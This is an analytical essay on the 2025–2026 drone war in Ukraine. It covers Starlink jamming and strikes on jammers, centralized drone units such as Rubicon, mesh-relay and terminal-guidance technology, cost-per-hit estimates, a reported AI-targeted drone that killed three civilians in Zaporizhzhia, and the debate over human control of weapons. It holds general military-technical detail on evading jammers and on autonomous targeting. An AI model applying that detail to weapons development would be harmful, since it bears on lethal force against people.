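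Ukraine then targeted the jammers. On August 25, its General Staff reported a strike on a Starlink jamming station in occupied Crimea, 206 kilometers from the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026), a Washington think tank. Earlier strikes had also reduced the air defenses that might have protected such sites. Euromaidan Press cited a General Staff count of 81 Russian air defense systems destroyed that spring.

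Andrew Weiss, who spoke alongside Massicot in August, said Russia had no counter in place. On September 23, Farrell (2026) reported in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* that Ukrainian drones were still hunting Russian supply traffic every day, but cautioned that the advantage was "not set in stone". His article followed a crew that launched a different drone, the Zozulia, which has a gasoline engine and wooden propeller and also uses satellite internet.

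By then the campaign had lasted almost six months. "Weeks or months" seems about right for a single device, since Russia began jamming Starlink after about three months. That estimate is too pessimistic for a campaign with several types of drone, steady production and the means to attack the jammers.

It is harder to say how much the campaign hurt the Russian army. Massicot reported shortages of food, water and fuel in Crimea, but she said the military there was meeting its own needs first, so much of the shortage fell on civilians. Empty gas stations are therefore weaker evidence of trouble at the front than they might seem.

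### Does central control help Russia?

The March article implied that central control helped Russia, at least in jamming. Around the end of 2024, the Institute for the Study of War expected central control to hurt Russia's drone forces. Moscow was breaking up informal drone teams and placing their work under the defense ministry. The institute's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* argued that this could slow innovation, because independence had helped operators on both sides adapt to jamming.

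That forecast did poorly in 2025, largely because of Rubicon, a drone organization that the Russian defense minister set up in August 2024. It combined research, purchasing, training and combat units. According to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), its teams attacked Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles well behind the front and helped Russia retake the land that Ukraine held in Kursk. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka attributed some Russian advances to Rubicon, because they could no longer supply their forward positions. By August 2025, Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* found that Russian drones were partly achieving this interdiction, which neither side had previously managed with aircraft.

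Regular Russian units also planned their drone flights more tightly. In the summer of 2025, one Russian army divided its 32 kilometers of front into 18 sectors, some covering the first 5 kilometers beyond the Ukrainian front line and others the next 5. It allotted them 560 drones a day (17 to 18 per kilometer of front), including 111 fiber-optic drones. Rubicon handled targets farther back. This is a larger version of the coordination that Gibbons-Neff and Shyvala described. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concluded that Russia had narrowed the gap with Ukraine without achieving a breakthrough.

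Rubicon is also an odd example of central control, because the ministry gave it some of the freedom that good Ukrainian units already had. It gets drones straight from manufacturers and tells them what needs fixing. It pays well and could at first be picky about recruits. Growth has made this harder to keep up. Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later by lowering its standards and taking drone teams from ordinary brigades.

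Ukraine was also centralizing its drone forces. Zelensky signed a decree creating a separate drone branch in February 2024, a month before the Kreminna article, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UK company developing EW-proof drones for Ukraine* (2024). The branch, called the Unmanned Systems Forces, later took over the regiments and brigades of the Drone Line program. Those units had recruited many of the best pilots from ordinary brigades, which weakened the brigades for a while, much as Rubicon's recruiting did in Russia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also found friction between the drone branch and the army corps commanders who run the ground battle, because the branch's units support the corps but usually don't take orders from the corps commanders.

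The supply-route campaign combined the two approaches. Azov's soldiers put Starlink on the Hornet on their own initiative, and the manufacturer welcomed the change. The defense ministry then announced $113 million for the units best at such strikes. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) similarly credit Ukraine's success to a network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools more than to the drones.

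Central control seems to help Russia spread good ideas. It may even make Russia better at this than Ukraine, which usually innovates first. It helps much less when someone has to notice a problem and report it to a superior. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* gives the example of Russia's use of Starlink at the front, which analysts had called a weakness for years before Moscow paid attention. SpaceX cut off the unauthorized Russian terminals in February 2026, two months before Ukraine's Starlink-equipped drones began hunting Russian trucks.

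### Who held the advantage in autumn 2026?

Ukraine probably held the advantage in drone warfare at the front and up to about 200 kilometers behind it. The supply-route campaign is the best evidence for the area behind the front. The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's new air power paradigm* (2026) reported earlier in the year that Ukraine had more short-range drones at the front than Russia, reversing Russia's gains of 2025.

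The movement of the front line is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Russia gained an average of 120 square miles a month in the year to June 2026, according to figures from the Ukrainian group DeepState in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 8–15, 2026* (2026). In October, by ISW's count, Russia lost more ground than it gained for the second month in a row. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports ISW's view that Russia had lost the initiative in much of the war zone. Ukraine's General Staff, which has an obvious interest in a high number, said a record 54,400 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in October.

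November was closer to a draw. ISW found a net Russian gain of just under 8 square miles (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*), while Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties rose to 68,104. An analyst newsletter, Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, instead reported six straight weeks of net Russian territorial losses up to November 30. According to the newsletter, Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength, but Ukraine took no ground in the last week of the month. Drones explain only part of the Russian slowdown, since Russia was also struggling to recruit enough soldiers to replace those it lost.

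Russia was stronger in long-range bombardment. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia stepped up its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones during 2026. Massicot said Russia also fired more ballistic missiles at Kyiv once the city had run out of Patriot interceptors.

Some well-informed people doubted that Ukraine's advantage would last. According to Legalov's Radio Svoboda article *Россия развивается* (2026), Schmidt wrote in The Washington Post in early September that he had returned from Ukraine more alarmed than at any time since the war began. Schmidt's companies sell drones to Ukraine, which gives him a motive to warn of the danger but also lets him see better than most people how quickly Russia is catching up.

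## Did jamming lead to drones that find their own targets?

Jamming was partly responsible. It gave both armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone once a person has picked the target, and by 2025 Ukrainian pilots were using such drones every day. Jamming explains much less about drones that pick their own targets, because armies can get around a jammer and still keep a person in control.

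### Cable, relay or computer

The simplest way around a jammer is a fiber-optic cable, which also gives the pilot a clear picture all the way down, even behind a hill or below the treetops. The main drawback is weight, since a drone that carries more cable can carry less battery or explosive. The cable can also snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot. Radio drones therefore remained the majority. In one Russian army's sector plan from the summer of 2025, only about one drone in five was fiber-optic.

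Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia has also built a sturdier radio link for its long-range drones. The link is a mesh network, in which each drone carries a radio that relays signals for the others. Ground stations near the front or along the borders of Russia and Belarus send commands that pass from drone to drone, and video returns through the same network. If one radio drops out, the signal can take another route. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, compared this to a bucket brigade with several lines of people side by side.

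On September 29, Russia released footage of a strike on the Inkom business center in Kyiv, filmed from a drone that was still under remote control despite the city's jammers. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled nearly 3 kilometers above and relayed the signal. From that height the horizon is almost 200 kilometers away, so hills and buildings rarely block the signal. The relay is also close to the attacking drone. If a jammer as powerful as the relay were 1 kilometer from the attacker, its signal would be only 9 times stronger than the relay's, compared with 2,500 times in the earlier example of a vehicle with its own jammer.

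A mesh network requires several drones to survive over defended territory, and every radio that transmits can give away its position. Mesh networks also move Russia away from autonomy, because Shaheds originally flew to preset coordinates with nobody steering, and the mesh radios let pilots steer some of them.

Terminal guidance lets a drone without a cable keep flying toward its target after it loses its radio link near the end of the flight. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, marks it and flips a switch. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. Portable Russian jammers protect an area of roughly 200–300 meters around them, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous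 Warfare*. At 60 kilometers per hour, a drone crosses 300 meters in 18 seconds, so it doesn't need to fly alone for long. Terminal guidance could have saved a flight like that of the third drone near Kreminna, which failed about a dozen yards short.

With terminal guidance, the software will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily the weak spot that a good pilot would aim for. A fully autonomous drone needs no link at any stage, and nobody checks what it is about to hit.

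### How much does guidance improve the odds?

In her CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different organizations agreed on these figures. But nobody seems to have counted flights, and some of her interviewees sell the software.

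The numbers are also hard to reconcile. CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right only if unguided drones hit about 20 percent of the time. If they hit 10 percent of the time, guidance would make success seven to eight times more likely. According to the same study, skilled pilots hit 30–50 percent of the time without guidance, so it might make them as little as 1.4 times more likely to succeed.

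"Success" here means landing within what operators call a "reasonable radius", a looser standard than destroying the target. The two figures may also cover different flights. A pilot can lock onto a target only after finding it, so the 70–80 percent may leave out drones that crashed or found nothing on the way, while the 10–20 percent probably includes them. Guidance probably does improve the success rate, but by less than the estimate suggests.

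Jamming, some of it Ukraine's own, is only one of four causes of failure in the study. Pilots also make mistakes, partly because the video can reach them two or three seconds late. Hills and buildings block the signal, and moving targets are hard to hit. Guidance helps with all of these problems, so even a correct estimate would not measure how much it helps against Russian jammers.

Guidance looks worth buying even with a much smaller improvement. If a $500 drone hits 20 percent of the time, each hit takes five drones on average and costs $2,500. At a 70 percent hit rate, a guided drone could cost up to $1,750 without raising the cost per hit, so an army could pay up to $1,250 for the guidance. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. At the higher price, the guided drone would cost $600 and break even at a 24 percent hit rate.

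This sum counts every hit as equal, although one may destroy a tank and another only scratch it. It leaves out the danger to a crew that has to launch five times, and the chance that the target drives off after the first miss. It also leaves out range. The partly AI-guided Hornet costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, so even if 70 percent of them hit, each hit would cost about $8,600. But the Hornet can reach a truck more than 100 kilometers away, which a $500 quadcopter can't do. The largest omission is the harm done by hitting the wrong target, which is hard to put in dollars.

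### What happened in combat

*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (Chivers, The New York Times, 2025) describes the clearest case of software overcoming jamming. A Russian drone team had apparently moved into warehouses in the occupied border village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. A second pilot, Lipa, then tried a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt. Lipa and his navigator agreed on a building, and Lipa engaged the software. The drone lost its connection on the way down but kept going and hit an outside wall.

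It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone. It was also a single success against a stationary building, with a different pilot and aircraft from the earlier attempts. Still, people had chosen the target, jamming had defeated the two earlier attempts, and the link failed again on the third, so it is hard to explain the hit without the software. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots told Chivers of thousands more since.

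Chivers also followed NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company whose Underdog module adds terminal guidance to other makers' drones. In a field test, a drone repeatedly dived at a moving SUV, and the driver could not evade it. The test took place in daylight, with no other traffic or obstacles. The company had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. But technicians at the front told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons were brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Their account is hard to reconcile with CSIS's figure of 70–80 percent, unless most pilots are not very skilled.

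On July 6, 2026, a small, fixed-wing Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that no one was piloting it (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

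People had still made most of the decisions. They chose the gas station, loaded terrain images so that the drone could follow landmarks, and trained the software to recognize objects such as propane tanks. The drone selected only which object at the gas station to hit. Under the definition used here, that makes it fully autonomous, but only within a small area that someone had chosen. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." The drone hit a wall while heading for something else, so the software apparently hadn't selected the three people who died as targets.

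The physical evidence is fairly good. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas. The computer was not encrypted, so they could examine the images and the code. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the Kramer article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, and the account of what the code contained comes from Ukrainian officials. Missing antennas alone would prove little, since a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one either, but it is much harder to find another explanation for the camera, computer and recognition software together.

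The evidence for Ukraine's "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar in 2024 is weaker. It comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He said that ten quadcopters flew off with no video or control link, under the rule "Everything it sees will be killed". A later inspection with piloted drones found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. If each hit took one drone, about three in ten succeeded, which is no better than a competent pilot. The inspection could not show what the other seven had aimed at.

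Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defense minister, told the Times in July 2026 that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system. According to Meduza, Ukrainian forces are running such tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

### What Ukrainian policy allows

Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, this would outlaw the Bumblebee and every Underdog module, although the Ukrainian government helped fund Underdog's maker. UNITED24 Media more plausibly reports that defense ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous targeting of humans, and says that officials were discussing looser rules with defense companies.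 Either of the last two versions would allow a pilot to pick a truck and then let the software steer.

These rules seem to be ministry practice rather than law. Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media, and no legal definition of them, according to CSIS. A specialist interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said the country has no regulation limiting military AI. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI center, denies that Ukraine is developing AI-driven autonomous weapons and insists that people still make the final decision, Euromaidan Press reported. His position could be consistent with Fedorov's tests in Crimea, because a ministry can change its own rules quickly and may exempt tests from them.

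Ukraine's record at the UN is similarly mixed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia voted against it. But Ukraine co-sponsored a separate resolution on military AI. In a submission under that resolution, it listed fully autonomous weapons, loss of human control and flawed target identification among the risks, but did not announce a ban.

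No treaty covers such weapons. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that draft UN rules no longer required a person to check the target before a strike. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) reported that 128 countries were due to meet in Geneva that November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

### The dispute over human control

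Ukrainians who defend battlefield AI usually cite survival first. Tsvok did so in an interview with Gatopoulos and Arhirova for *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, and said AI already reduces risks to soldiers facing a larger army. Drone pilots have become prime targets, so weapons that need fewer launches or no pilot keep some of them alive. Most defenders do not ask for full autonomy. Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă, in *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), that people still make the decision to attack.

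Some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This is a good argument for software that can call off an attack, but a weaker one for the Zaporizhzhia drone. Nothing in the reporting suggests that software trained to find propane tanks could also call off an attack when a student was standing nearby.

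Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign told Chivers that letting machines select targets "is a moral line that should not be crossed." Better software might reduce misidentification, but it would not resolve this objection. Recognizing an object also doesn't establish whether it should be attacked. One Ukrainian system in the CSIS study can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, but a minivan may carry soldiers or a family, and an infantryman may be trying to surrender. When two Russians surrendered to ground robots in 2025, they needed a person to read their cardboard sign.

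Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators under pressure defer to the machine. With terminal guidance, the operator may also be unable to intervene. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines a human "on the loop" as a supervisor who can override the weapon, but nobody can do that if jamming has cut the link. Underdog's lock range grew from 400 meters to 2,000, so at 60 kilometers per hour the time a drone might fly beyond recall rose from 24 seconds to two minutes, long enough for a car full of civilians to arrive. The override is therefore least reliable in heavy jamming, when pilots most need the software.

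Accountability is also difficult because a drone with no data link may leave no video or operator log, as Small Wars Journal notes. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn a lot because some drones failed to explode and the computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, which would also make a mistaken Ukrainian strike harder to investigate. Someone decided to send an armed drone to a civilian gas station in Zaporizhzhia, so the main responsibility there seems clear enough, but human control over that decision did not protect anyone.

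Even some developers are uneasy. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, the physicist who co-founded NORDA, though visits to a military cemetery in Lviv persuade him to continue. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. Ukraine's talks about looser rules suggest that she has reason to worry.

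### How much of this was because of jamming?

Jamming was probably the largest single reason for the development of terminal guidance. Bigun turned to software after pilots told him and his colleagues that countermeasures, including jammers, were reducing their success rates. The timing also fits. Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, the month of the Kreminna article, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Russia began serial production of the Tyuvik, a homing drone built to resist jamming, in May 2025.

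But terminal guidance would be useful even without jamming, because it also helps when video lags, targets move or pilots are inexperienced. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which matters to an army short of people. Cheap chips made terminal guidance possible. If the module cost $2,000 instead of $100, it would fail the cost test above, and few armies would put one on a $500 drone that flies once.

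Jamming explains less of the step from terminal guidance to full autonomy. A pilot with terminal guidance needs a working link only until the target is in view, so removing the pilot helps against jamming mainly when the link fails before then. Removing the pilot saves labor on every flight. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, and Russia sent such drones in waves. Piloting six drones at once would normally take six people. Ukraine's military has a similar motive. CSIS describes the military's central aim as removing soldiers from direct combat.

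Most drones did not become autonomous in response to jamming. In 2024, when jamming was already a serious problem, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. At the end of 2025, Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.
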